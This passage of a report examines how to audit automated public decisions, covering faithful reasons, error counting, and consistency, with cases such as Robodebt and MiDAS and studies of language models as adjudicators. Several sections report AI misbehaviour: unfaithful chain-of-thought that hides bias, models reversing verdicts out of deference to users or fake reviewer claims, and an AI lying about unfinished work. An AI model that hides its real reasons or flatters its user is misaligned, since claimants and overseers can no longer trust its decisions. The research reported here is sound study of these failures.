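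These figures come from exam questions rather than case files, and newer models may do better. The figures also depend on how researchers classify the texts. Three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justified biased answers to ordinary questions, without planted hints, and did not disclose the bias. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but far from perfect.

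How much this matters depends on the kind of decision. If a claim is refused because an income of 1,240 is over a limit of 1,200, anyone can check the comparison, and if the income figure is right, the refusal is right regardless of what led the model to write it. For such decisions, Olsen and colleagues seem right that a sound legal justification is enough, provided the claimant can also check the facts.

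In decisions that involve judgment, however, a system may apply valid reasons unequally. Suppose a model drafts an asylum refusal and lists three inconsistencies in the claimant's account. They may be real and serious enough to justify disbelieving her, yet the model might have overlooked the same inconsistencies in a claimant of another nationality. Nobody could discover this from the letter, but an agency could by running the case again with only the nationality changed. For such decisions, the agency therefore needs to test the system as well as read its reasons.

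### Good reasoning and correct outcomes

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, including Olsen, tested whether thorough reasons are a sign of a correct decision. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason through each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and rated how comprehensive each step was.

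The model received its instructions in three versions, one of which set out the Court's method step by step. That version produced the most comprehensive reasoning, but its predictions were no more accurate. Accuracy ranged from 77 to 82 per cent, and answering "violation" every time would have scored 77 per cent. Across 60 rated instances, comprehensiveness was almost uncorrelated with a correct prediction (r = 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Reasoning scored an average of 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong.

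In a case about a Turkish prisoner, the model wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the state's interference was unlawful. That finding would have settled the case, but the model moved on to the next step without making it. A reader impressed by the length of the analysis could easily miss this.

The study is too small to prove that there is no relationship. The 60 instances come from only 22 cases, and the model got four or five of those wrong under each set of instructions. Nearly all the ratings were high, and the students' exact scores agreed little more than chance would predict. Both would tend to hide any correlation. Even if one treats the instances as independent, the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. Still, an agency that wants to use well-written reasons as evidence of correct decisions would itself have to show that the two are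 related, and this study offers little support for that.

### Indicators for reasons

The simplest indicator is the share of refusals that state the rule, the decisive facts with their values, and the source of each fact. An auditor can estimate it by reading a random sample. The Hungarian childcare decision would not count, since it did not identify the decisive fact. A refusal that gave an income of 1,240 without listing the payments would not count either, because the source of the figure would be missing.

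A more direct test is whether people can use the reasons to find a planted error. An agency could recruit 200 people who resemble its claimants and give each of them a fictional claimant's payslips and a refusal letter. Half of the letters would rest on an error, such as a payment counted twice. The correct letters are needed because some people will suspect a mistake in any refusal. If 60 of the 100 people with a faulty letter identified the error, but 50 of the 100 with a correct letter also reported one, the letter would be making people suspicious without helping them much. The agency could run the same test on a short letter, a counterfactual and an itemised list, and adopt whichever worked best.

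Another measure, taken from court files, is the share of challenged decisions in which the authority relied on a reason it had not given to the claimant. This would have exposed the Hungarian problem early. But it covers only people who went to court, so a low figure could also mean that most people who received poor reasons did not go to court.

When a language model writes the reasons, the agency should also measure their faithfulness. It can change a fact that the reasons describe as decisive and see whether the outcome changes, then change one that should be irrelevant, such as nationality, and see whether the outcome stays the same. It should run each version several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same file. If refusals are just as frequent after the three inconsistencies are removed from an asylum interview, the inconsistencies were probably not the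 reason for the refusals.

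## Errors and how to count them

Clear and faithful reasons help people find mistakes in their own cases, but they do not show how many of an agency's decisions are wrong. Someone must first decide what an error is and whose answer to treat as right, and then count the errors.

### Four kinds of error

An agency may get the facts wrong, as when the benefits program in the earlier example counted one payment twice. It may misapply the rule to correct facts, for instance by holding a parent of two to the income limit for people without children. It may correctly apply its own rule when that rule conflicts with the statute or the constitution. Or it may reach the right outcome but treat someone unfairly, as the Hungarian authority did when it correctly ended a childcare benefit without telling the parent why.

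A check that finds one of these errors can miss the others. Programmers usually test software against a specification, which is a good way to find misapplied rules. But a program that correctly implements an unlawful specification passes every test. So does a program that will later receive false data, because the testers supply the test data themselves.

Correctness concerns only the outcome, so a decision with the right outcome is correct even if the procedure was unfair. A court may still annul it. Agencies should count such cases separately. If they add missing hearings to wrongly refused claims, nobody can tell from the total whether eligible people are going without money.

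### Whose answer counts as right

Some legal questions, such as whether an applicant is over 66, have an answer that anyone can look up, but many do not. Whether an asylum seeker would face persecution at home depends on a forecast and on events nobody can verify, and competent adjudicators who read the same file often disagree.

Even an ordinary word can stay in dispute for years, and a system's error rate changes with the definition used. In a South African case about a welfare grant, the state treated any money that reached an applicant as income. The High Court ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. If a cousin sends an applicant cash once and the agency refuses the grant because of it, the refusal is an error under the court's definition but not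 under the state's.

Counting errors requires a reference decision, an outcome to treat as right. Appeal outcomes are the easiest to obtain, since tribunals produce them anyway, and they carry legal authority. But they cover only decisions that people chose to appeal. A tribunal may also hear evidence that the first official never had, so a reversal can mean that the original outcome was wrong even though nobody was careless.

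An agency can instead draw closed cases at random and have experienced adjudicators decide them again, ideally without seeing the first outcome. This avoids the selection problem, but it costs more, the adjudicators may disagree, and if they work only from the file, they rely on any false facts in it.

When a decision rested on a prediction, later events can serve as the reference. A judge who released a defendant expecting him to return to court can check whether he did. However, a bad result does not prove a bad decision, since some low-risk defendants will also miss court.

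Developers often measure a program's accuracy by its agreement with past decisions, because an agency has thousands of them on file. This measures how closely the program imitates officials. If officials got 13 per cent of past claims wrong, a program that copied them perfectly, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent, while a program that made no mistakes would score 87 per cent. The method is easier to defend when the past decisions come from a court with final authority on the law, as in the test of GPT-5.4 on European human rights cases.

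### How reversal rates mislead

Suppose an agency's software decides 10,000 benefit claims, and 6,000 of the claimants are eligible.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 5,100 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Not eligible | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Total | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

The software makes 1,300 errors, of which 900 are wrong refusals and 400 are wrong approvals. Its overall error rate is 13 per cent, but 20 per cent of its 4,500 refusals are wrong.

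Suppose that 270 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 180 of the rightly refused, and that the tribunal always decides correctly. It then reverses 270 of the 450 decisions appealed, or 60 per cent. A journalist could report that the agency gets most of its refusals wrong. The agency could reply that tribunals overturn only 6 per cent of its 4,500 refusals. Both percentages are accurate, but the share of refusals that were wrong is 20 per cent.

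The reversal rate is too high here because people with a good case appeal more often. In the example 30 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, but only 5 per cent of the rightly refused. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *r* the share of rightly refused people who appeal, then

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60 per cent. An outsider who knew *w* and *r* could calculate *e* from this result, but the appeal figures do not include them. They show only that 270 refusals were wrong and 180 were right. The other 4,050 could each be right or wrong, so the true error rate among refusals could be anything from 6 to 96 per cent.

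Trends in the reversal rate can also mislead. If the agency halved its wrong refusals to 450 and people went on appealing at the same rates, the reversal rate would fall from 60 to 43 per cent. If it made just as many wrong refusals but wrote such poor refusal letters that only 10 per cent of the wrongly refused appealed, the rate would fall further, to 33 per cent.

None of the 400 wrong approvals reaches the tribunal, because people who receive money they are not owed have no reason to appeal. In some procedures, another party might appeal, such as an employer who contests a former worker's unemployment benefit, but most benefit schemes have no such party.

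The error rate also depends on what the agency divides by, so a rate quoted without its denominator is of little use. The 900 wrong refusals are 20 per cent of all refusals but 15 per cent of eligible claimants. A claimant who has been refused cares about the 20 per cent, while a minister who wants to know what share of eligible claimants the scheme wrongly refuses should ask for the 15 per cent.

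### Outcomes that nobody sees

A benefits agency can find out whether it wrongly refused a claimant by checking what she earned. Unnecessary detentions are harder to identify, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains 300. Of those released, 105 (15 per cent) miss their hearing. The court's records cannot show how many of the detained defendants would have missed theirs. If 15 per cent of them would also have done so, that is 45 people, and the judges would have detained the other 255 needlessly. If the figure were 60 per cent, that is 180 people, and the judges would have detained 120 needlessly.

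The same gap affects a risk score trained on those records. Judges notice things in the courtroom that nobody writes down, such as a relative who promises to bring the defendant back. If they release defendants who have such a relative and detain others with the same criminal record, the developers see outcomes only for the safer group, and the score will underestimate the risk of the rest.

Researchers can recover part of the missing information where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. If one judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and another 70 per cent, the lenient judge's files show what happened to many people whom the strict judge would have held. They don't show what the 10 per cent whom the lenient judge detained would have done if released.

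Kleinberg and colleagues used such comparisons in a 2018 study of bail. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites the study's estimate that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 42 per cent with no change in crime. That would be impressive, but the estimate comes from a simulation. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released.

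Fraud units create the same problem when they investigate only the claims that software flags, because they never learn how much fraud the software misses. They can easily fix this by also investigating some unflagged claims at random, but a court can't so readily release defendants at random.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the benefits agency. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. When the two differed, the software could calculate a debt by spreading the annual income evenly over the year, with much less human investigation than before.

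A simplified example with invented amounts shows what went wrong. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, which is A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. In January she stops work to study, and for the next 13 fortnights she receives a benefit of A$500 and truthfully reports no income. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and records an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit stops at that income, the software calculates a debt of A$6,500, the full amount she received, although she owes nothing.

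Deanna Amato worked full-time for half the tax year and studied for the rest. Her test case in the Federal Court led the government to admit in 2019 that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. The law required officials to consider what a person actually earned in a given fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. The software applied the rule as its designers intended, but the rule itself was unlawful.

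Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission on the scheme. He reports in The Conversation that, among recipients with income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, as did about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings, and more than 80 per cent had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

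The earliest useful indicator would have been the share of pilot debts that matched people's payslips. An official could have sampled 100 debts in early 2015 and asked for the payslips, and the problem would have been plain within weeks.

The next warning came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which began questioning averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister put the number of rulings against averaging at 424, none of which the government appealed. Carney counted 220. According to The Canberra Times, another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. By the minister's count, the tribunal rejected averaging in about 79 per cent of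 these cases.

Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that just 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts came before the tribunal, so an official who looked only at the share of debts overturned would have seen almost no sign of a problem. But Carney had found the method unlawful, and a single reasoned decision of that kind should have been enough for the agency to stop and take legal advice. An agency that tracks reversals should record the ground for each one as well as the number.

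The public could not easily raise the alarm, because the tribunal heard these cases in private at its first level. An appeal by the government would have moved them to a public level. Carney accuses the government of avoiding appeals for this reason.

Coglianese and Lai suggest that errors in a common algorithm may be easier to fix than errors spread across many officials. This was technically true of Robodebt, since one decision in November 2019 ended the practice of raising debts based solely on averaged income, but that decision came 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The government reduced the affected debts to zero in 2020, and by June 2026 the scheme had cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

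### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state also let the program decide many of the cases without an official. The penalty was four times the sum in dispute, and the state collected it from people's wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed MiDAS's fraud findings. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports the results of the first round, which the agency carried out with the federal Department of Labor. Reviewers examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent) of those they examined.

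A wider review, finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reports that the agency reversed 43,928 of them, about 70 per cent. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the cases the computer had decided alone and 44 per cent of those it had passed to an investigator. Many findings were therefore wrong even when a human had handled the case. The gap between the two rates does not measure how many errors the investigators prevented, because they may have received a different mix of cases.

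These are among the best error figures for any automated decision system, because they include people who never appealed. Their weakness is that the agency reviewed its own work, and heavy criticism before the review may have made it more willing to reverse doubtful cases.

They also allow a rare check on the reversal rate. The state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That is a reversal rate of about 92 per cent, compared with 70 per cent among people who did not appeal. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the bias is in the expected direction. It is much smaller than in the example of the 10,000 claims because who appeals has little effect on the rate when nearly everyone has a good case.

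Here the reversal rate would have given good warning in 2014, as soon as the first appeals were decided, but the agency's notices that year were so inadequate that many people could not appeal in time. Checking a random sample would have been quicker. If 85 per cent of the computer's findings were wrong, a supervisor who checked 20 in the first month would have found about 17 false accusations. Records reported by Government Technology show that agency officials should also have known of a problem with the data more than a year before they stopped using the program unattended.

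### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. Applicants apply online, and software checks them against government databases and their bank records. Anyone who received more than R624 in the month is refused, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else.

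On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared much of this unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people stayed on them after losing a job or finishing their studies. Judge Twala agreed with the state that it needed safeguards against fraud, but found the bank check unfair because it ignored what a deposit was for. He struck down both checks, ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, and redefined income. The errors in this case therefore include false facts, an unlawful rule and an unfair procedure.

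The state appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). Until it rules, nobody can say for certain which refusals based on a bank deposit were wrong.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the hearing that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The failure rate alone does not show whether the refusals were right. Many ineligible people may appeal, because doing so online is easy. But since August 2021 the rules had also barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so an applicant whom a database wrongly listed as employed could not prove otherwise, and a tribunal that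 consulted the same database would confirm the mistake.

The best available estimate of the errors is much higher. In October 2021 researchers at the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit noted that the agency's unemployment data were one to two years old. They calculated that it was rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or 35 per cent. Brickhill gave a similar figure of up to 33 per cent of eligible people. The error rate among refusals could have been close to 100 per cent, because the unit's researchers thought that these mistakes might account for almost all rejections.

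The estimate is rough because it rests on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, and nobody re-decided any cases. It also predates the rules of April 2022, which gave the bank check priority over the databases. Still, it was a clear enough warning in October 2021 to justify a proper test.

A second warning came when those rules took effect and approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so some of the fall was deliberate. Interviewing a few hundred randomly chosen people whom the agency had just refused would have shown how much of the fall was due to error.

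The state's lawyers told the appeal court that officials could never process 15 million people a month by hand. That is a fair argument for automating the checks, but it doesn't justify failing to measure their accuracy. The number of interviews needed to measure it hardly depends on the number of applicants.

### Reviewing a random sample

American states have reviewed random samples of unemployment insurance decisions since the 1980s, under a federal programme now called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Each week a state samples benefit payments and denied claims. Investigators contact the claimant and employers, establish the facts again and compare their result with the original decision. Most states examine at least 480 payments and 450 denials a year.

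An agency has to sample every type of decision it makes. For example, a sample of benefit payments would not have revealed Michigan's false fraud findings. Sampling approvals as well as refusals is the only way to find errors that nobody will appeal.

The agency with 10,000 claims could reasonably draw 400 refusals and 400 approvals. Reviewers would expect to find about 80 wrong refusals and 29 wrong approvals. Refusals make up 45 per cent of all decisions and approvals 55 per cent, so weighting the two error rates by these shares gives an overall error rate of 13 per cent. The estimate for refusals would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and halving that margin would take four times as many files.

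The main burden is the reviewers' time. If each case takes three hours, including calls to the claimant and the employer, the 800 cases take 2,400 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one official's work. Reviewers who only read the file might need an hour per case, but they would miss a duplicate payment or an outdated employment record. The review also burdens claimants, some of whom have to answer the same questions twice and may fear losing a benefit they were rightly given.

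Small samples can miss rare faults. If a bug affects one decision in 500, a random sample of 400 cases has a 45 per cent chance of containing no example. Agencies need other ways to find such faults, such as reviewing complaints and testing the system with unusual invented cases.

Reviewers may also have reasons to find few errors. In the American food assistance programme, SNAP, states review their own samples and can face financial penalties for a high error rate. Federal auditors reported in 2015 that the states' methods understated the rate, and the Department of Agriculture then published no national figure for 2015 or 2016. Understating errors is harder when a second reviewer from outside the agency decides some of the sampled cases without seeing the first reviewer's result.

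An error rate also needs a point of comparison. Coglianese and Lai rightly argue that the relevant question about an automated system is whether it does better than the people it would replace. Few agencies can answer this question, because most have never measured their officials' errors. An agency that plans to automate a decision should therefore start the sample review several months before it switches the system on.

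Reviewers must be free to question the agency's rules. A reviewer who followed the Robodebt instructions would have marked the debts as correct. At least one reviewer should work from the statute and recent tribunal decisions instead of the agency's manual, and should report to someone with the power to stop the program.

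## Consistency between like cases

Reviewing a random sample is slow because someone has to establish the right answer in every case. Consistency is easier to measure because a tester does not need to know which outcome is right. An agency is consistent if it gives the same outcome to the same case, or to cases that do not differ in any relevant way.

For the same reason, a consistent system can be badly wrong. Suppose the agency in the earlier example refused all 10,000 claims. It would treat every pair of like cases alike but wrongly refuse all 6,000 eligible claimants. Language models can fail in a similar way. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three models on picking significant genes from experimental data. The models returned nearly the same list on every run, yet some lists had no genes in common with the result of a standard statistical method.

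Inconsistency proves error where the law allows only one outcome. If an agency grants one claim and refuses an identical one, one of the decisions is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Where the law allows a range of outcomes, both decisions may be lawful, and the refused claimant can complain only of unequal treatment.

### Repeats, irrelevant changes and other decision-makers

Repeat consistency means that a decision-maker reaches the same outcome when given the same file again. A fixed-rule program does this automatically. Repeat consistency is hard to test in people because they may remember the file, but a tester can run a language model on the same file as often as the budget allows.

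Invariance means the outcome stays the same when only something legally irrelevant changes, such as the order of the documents. What counts as irrelevant is a legal question that somebody has to decide. A claimant's nationality is irrelevant to whether her income is over a limit, but it matters in an asylum claim, which depends on conditions in the country she fled.

Agreement compares two decision-makers on the same file. They may be two officials, two models, or one of each.

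A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had language models choose the better of two chatbot answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating its verdicts, but it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for an unbiased judge.

The program that refuses everyone passes all three tests, so a tester should also make changes that ought to alter the outcome. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change on Chinese criminal cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its list of applicable statutes when a material fact had changed, and 0.69 for getting the new list right. It seldom kept its list unchanged when the researchers added misleading text that should have made no difference.

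### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two adjudicators independently decide the same 100 cases, and each grants 80.

| | B grants | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grants | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| A refuses | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two decision-makers each grant 80 of the same 100 cases and agree on 74. That is only six more than expected by chance. If each granted 80 per cent of cases at random, without reading the files, they would on average both grant 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both refuse 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68.

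Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It is low because B would have approved 13 of the 20 people whom A refuses.

The table also gives a minimum error rate. If every case has one right outcome, at least one of the adjudicators is wrong in each of the 26 cases on which they differ. At least 26 of their 200 decisions (13 per cent) are therefore wrong.

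Kappa depends on how often the adjudicators grant. If each had granted 50 cases and they had again agreed on 74, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.48. For two programs that refuse everyone, kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero. An agency should publish the four counts in the table along with kappa, so that readers can see what produced it.

Raw agreement can make different models look more alike than they are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models on moral dilemmas. Pairs of models agreed on 63 to 77 per cent of the dilemmas, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.32 to 0.62.

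### Differences between asylum judges

The best-known measurements of human inconsistency come from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. The study quotes Robert Jackson, then Attorney General, who told Congress in 1940 that a judgment should not depend on "a purely fortuitous circumstance; namely the personality of the particular judge". In *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, Taylor replied that such disparities were an old problem in agency adjudication.

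Differences between judges have persisted. Immigration judges across the United States approved 35 per cent of asylum applications between 2018 and 2023, while the strictest judge in Minnesota approved 11 per cent, according to the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper. The national figure comes from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records.

That comparison does not by itself show that the Minnesota judge was unusually strict. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* warns against comparing judges on different courts, because their applicants come from different countries and differ in their access to lawyers, and judges deny 91 per cent of applicants who have none. Comparisons between judges on the same court are more informative, particularly where a clerk assigns cases at random. Each judge then receives a similar mix of cases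 over time, so a large and lasting gap in grant rates must come from the judges.

Random assignment does not show which judge is right. The strict judge may be refusing genuine refugees, the lenient one may be accepting false claims, or both may be making mistakes. It also does not show which applicants would have had a different outcome before another judge. If one judge grants 30 per cent of cases and another 70 per cent, they would disagree on at least 40 per cent of cases and possibly all of them. Two judges who each grant 50 per cent could also disagree on every case, so equal grant rates do not prove consistency.

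Chance also affects a judge's grant rate when the judge has decided few cases. A judge who would grant 35 per cent in the long run could easily grant between 22 and 48 per cent in a particular set of 50 cases. Gaps as wide as those in Miami are far too wide for chance to explain if each judge heard a reasonable number of cases.

Individual adjudicators are also inconsistent across their own cases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research on asylum decisions in which granting one case made a grant in the next case less likely. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders for disability benefits. Researchers found no significant relationship between how well an expert thought people functioned and how often that expert granted the benefit, and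 they found none among language models either. This doesn't rule out a relationship, but one would expect a strong one.

### Asking a language model twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a panel of US appeal judges had split. They used a language model to summarize the facts and the best arguments on both sides of each case, with the names changed. They then asked three models 20 times per case which party should win, using identical text and the settings that should have produced the least variation.

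When asked the same legal questions repeatedly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers about which party should win on 10.6 per cent of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The suppliers do not disclose enough to establish the cause. Their servers may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which can change the rounding and eventually a word in the answer. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. In a case about commercial speech, for instance, a model's answers differed on whether a restriction went further than necessary.

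These percentages include every question on which at least one of the 20 answers differed. If a model gives its less common answer one time in twenty, 20 runs have a 64 per cent chance of showing both answers, while two runs have only about a 10 per cent chance. A claim that a system is "95 per cent consistent" therefore means little without the number of runs.

Agreement between the models was also a poor guide to the courts' decisions. Pairs of models agreed 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but each model matched the court's decision only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have been slanted towards one side, or that similar training leads the models to give similar answers.

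All three models have been superseded, although the Home Office's asylum tools use GPT-4o. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on 15 split appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Given only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97 per cent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 93 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92 per cent. Some small models did so in only about 71 per cent. These figures are shares of runs, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of questions in the 2025 study.

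Clearer cases produce less variation. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs of a hypothetical dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. In a test outside law, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 times whether another AI system had been honest about leaving its work incomplete. Eight identical runs agreed on 91.1 per cent of the items. Most of the remaining disagreement was over whether the system had lied about the unfinished work or merely failed to mention it. The stronger models are thus now largely consistent when they judge the same case repeatedly, and the remaining variation is mainly in close cases.

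### Order, wording and pressure

To find out whether a change of wording matters, a tester has to know how often the model changes its answer when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) made this comparison for 25 models on four general, non-legal tasks. Rewording reduced agreement on all four, but the researchers considered the reduction large enough to matter in practice on only two.

The same check helps with Suttle and Lillis's main test of invariance, which used their real appeals. They gave each model one argument for each party, then swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The table compares the share of trials in which the winner changed with the disagreement that two identical runs would produce, calculated from the repeat figures. The calculated disagreement is a range because it depends on how the variation is spread across the cases.

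| Model | Usual answer on repeat | Expected disagreement between identical runs | Winner changed after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

The order clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was the most stable of the four models in the repeat test. GPT-5.1 is a borderline case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes may just be its ordinary variation. The comparison is rough because the models saw no arguments in the repeat test.

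Suttle and Lillis also showed each model its own decision, followed by an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 55 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 11 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10 per cent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the same kind of argument without its earlier answer, it departed from that answer in only 11 per cent of trials. The difference suggests that the model was deferring to the person who disagreed. A caseworker who objects to this model's draft and then sees it change should not treat the new answer as an independent opinion.

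The advocate's skill also mattered. Several models wrote the parties' arguments, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on which model judged. Whether this violates invariance is debatable, since a good lawyer may raise a relevant point that a poor one misses. But giving the advocates the arguments from the real case narrowed the gap only slightly, so presentation probably accounts for much of it. That would put claimants without a lawyer at a disadvantage.

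*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, also tested models under pressure, but outside legal cases. Nine leading models classified material such as unsafe requests and toxic posts, mostly items on which models tend to be unsure. Trivial changes altered 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts. Scripted objections over ten turns altered 25 to 71 per cent, usually for the worse. The most effective opening objection was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model under trivial changes but changed its verdict in 44 per cent of cases under sustained pressure, so an agency cannot infer one kind of stability from the other.

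The closest test for cited authority uses multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 per cent correctly from memory and 97.5 per cent when it had the right legal texts. When the researchers altered the texts to suggest a wrong answer, it got only 14.0 per cent right, although its instructions allowed it to disregard misleading material. This is an older model, and a lawyer given a falsified statute would also make mistakes. But the result matters for tools that look up law or country guidance, because a search that returns an outdated text could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

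Emotional appeals seem to have much less effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories barely changed the decisions of models applying explicit rules. In immigration scenarios the shift was 0.8 percentage points, mostly from one combination of scenario and model. *Judge AI* likewise found that sympathy for a defendant did not affect models' decisions.

### Showing a model earlier decisions

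An obvious way to make a model treat like cases alike is to show it how the agency decided similar ones. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 65 requests, such as refund and warranty claims, that were all close calls under written policies. These are not legal cases, but the task resembles a benefits officer's.

In one case, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. The researchers then added records of three past cases that were nearly identical but had weaker facts. The model never approved the guest's request when the records showed that the company had denied the earlier ones, and always approved it when the same records showed approvals.

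Across all the requests, changing the recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the records, but the researchers detected no such effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Even with outcomes removed from the past cases, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases with strong facts than after seeing cases with weak ones. The gap ranged from 13 to 41 points. Perhaps having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor compared with having no water at all. A claimant's outcome could therefore depend on which past cases the search returned, much as an asylum seeker's can depend on the judge.

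An agency that stores its new decisions for later use would also pass on its mistakes. One wrong refusal could tip the next close case towards refusal, and that refusal would then be stored too. Yao and colleagues recommend retesting both effects whenever the model changes, because the effects differed even between models from the same company.

### One system for everyone

The Miami figures are a strong argument for automation. If one program decided every asylum claim, no applicant would win or lose because of the judge assigned to her. Uniform treatment has value even where the law leaves room for judgment, since an applicant can hardly be expected to accept losing a claim that another judge would have granted.

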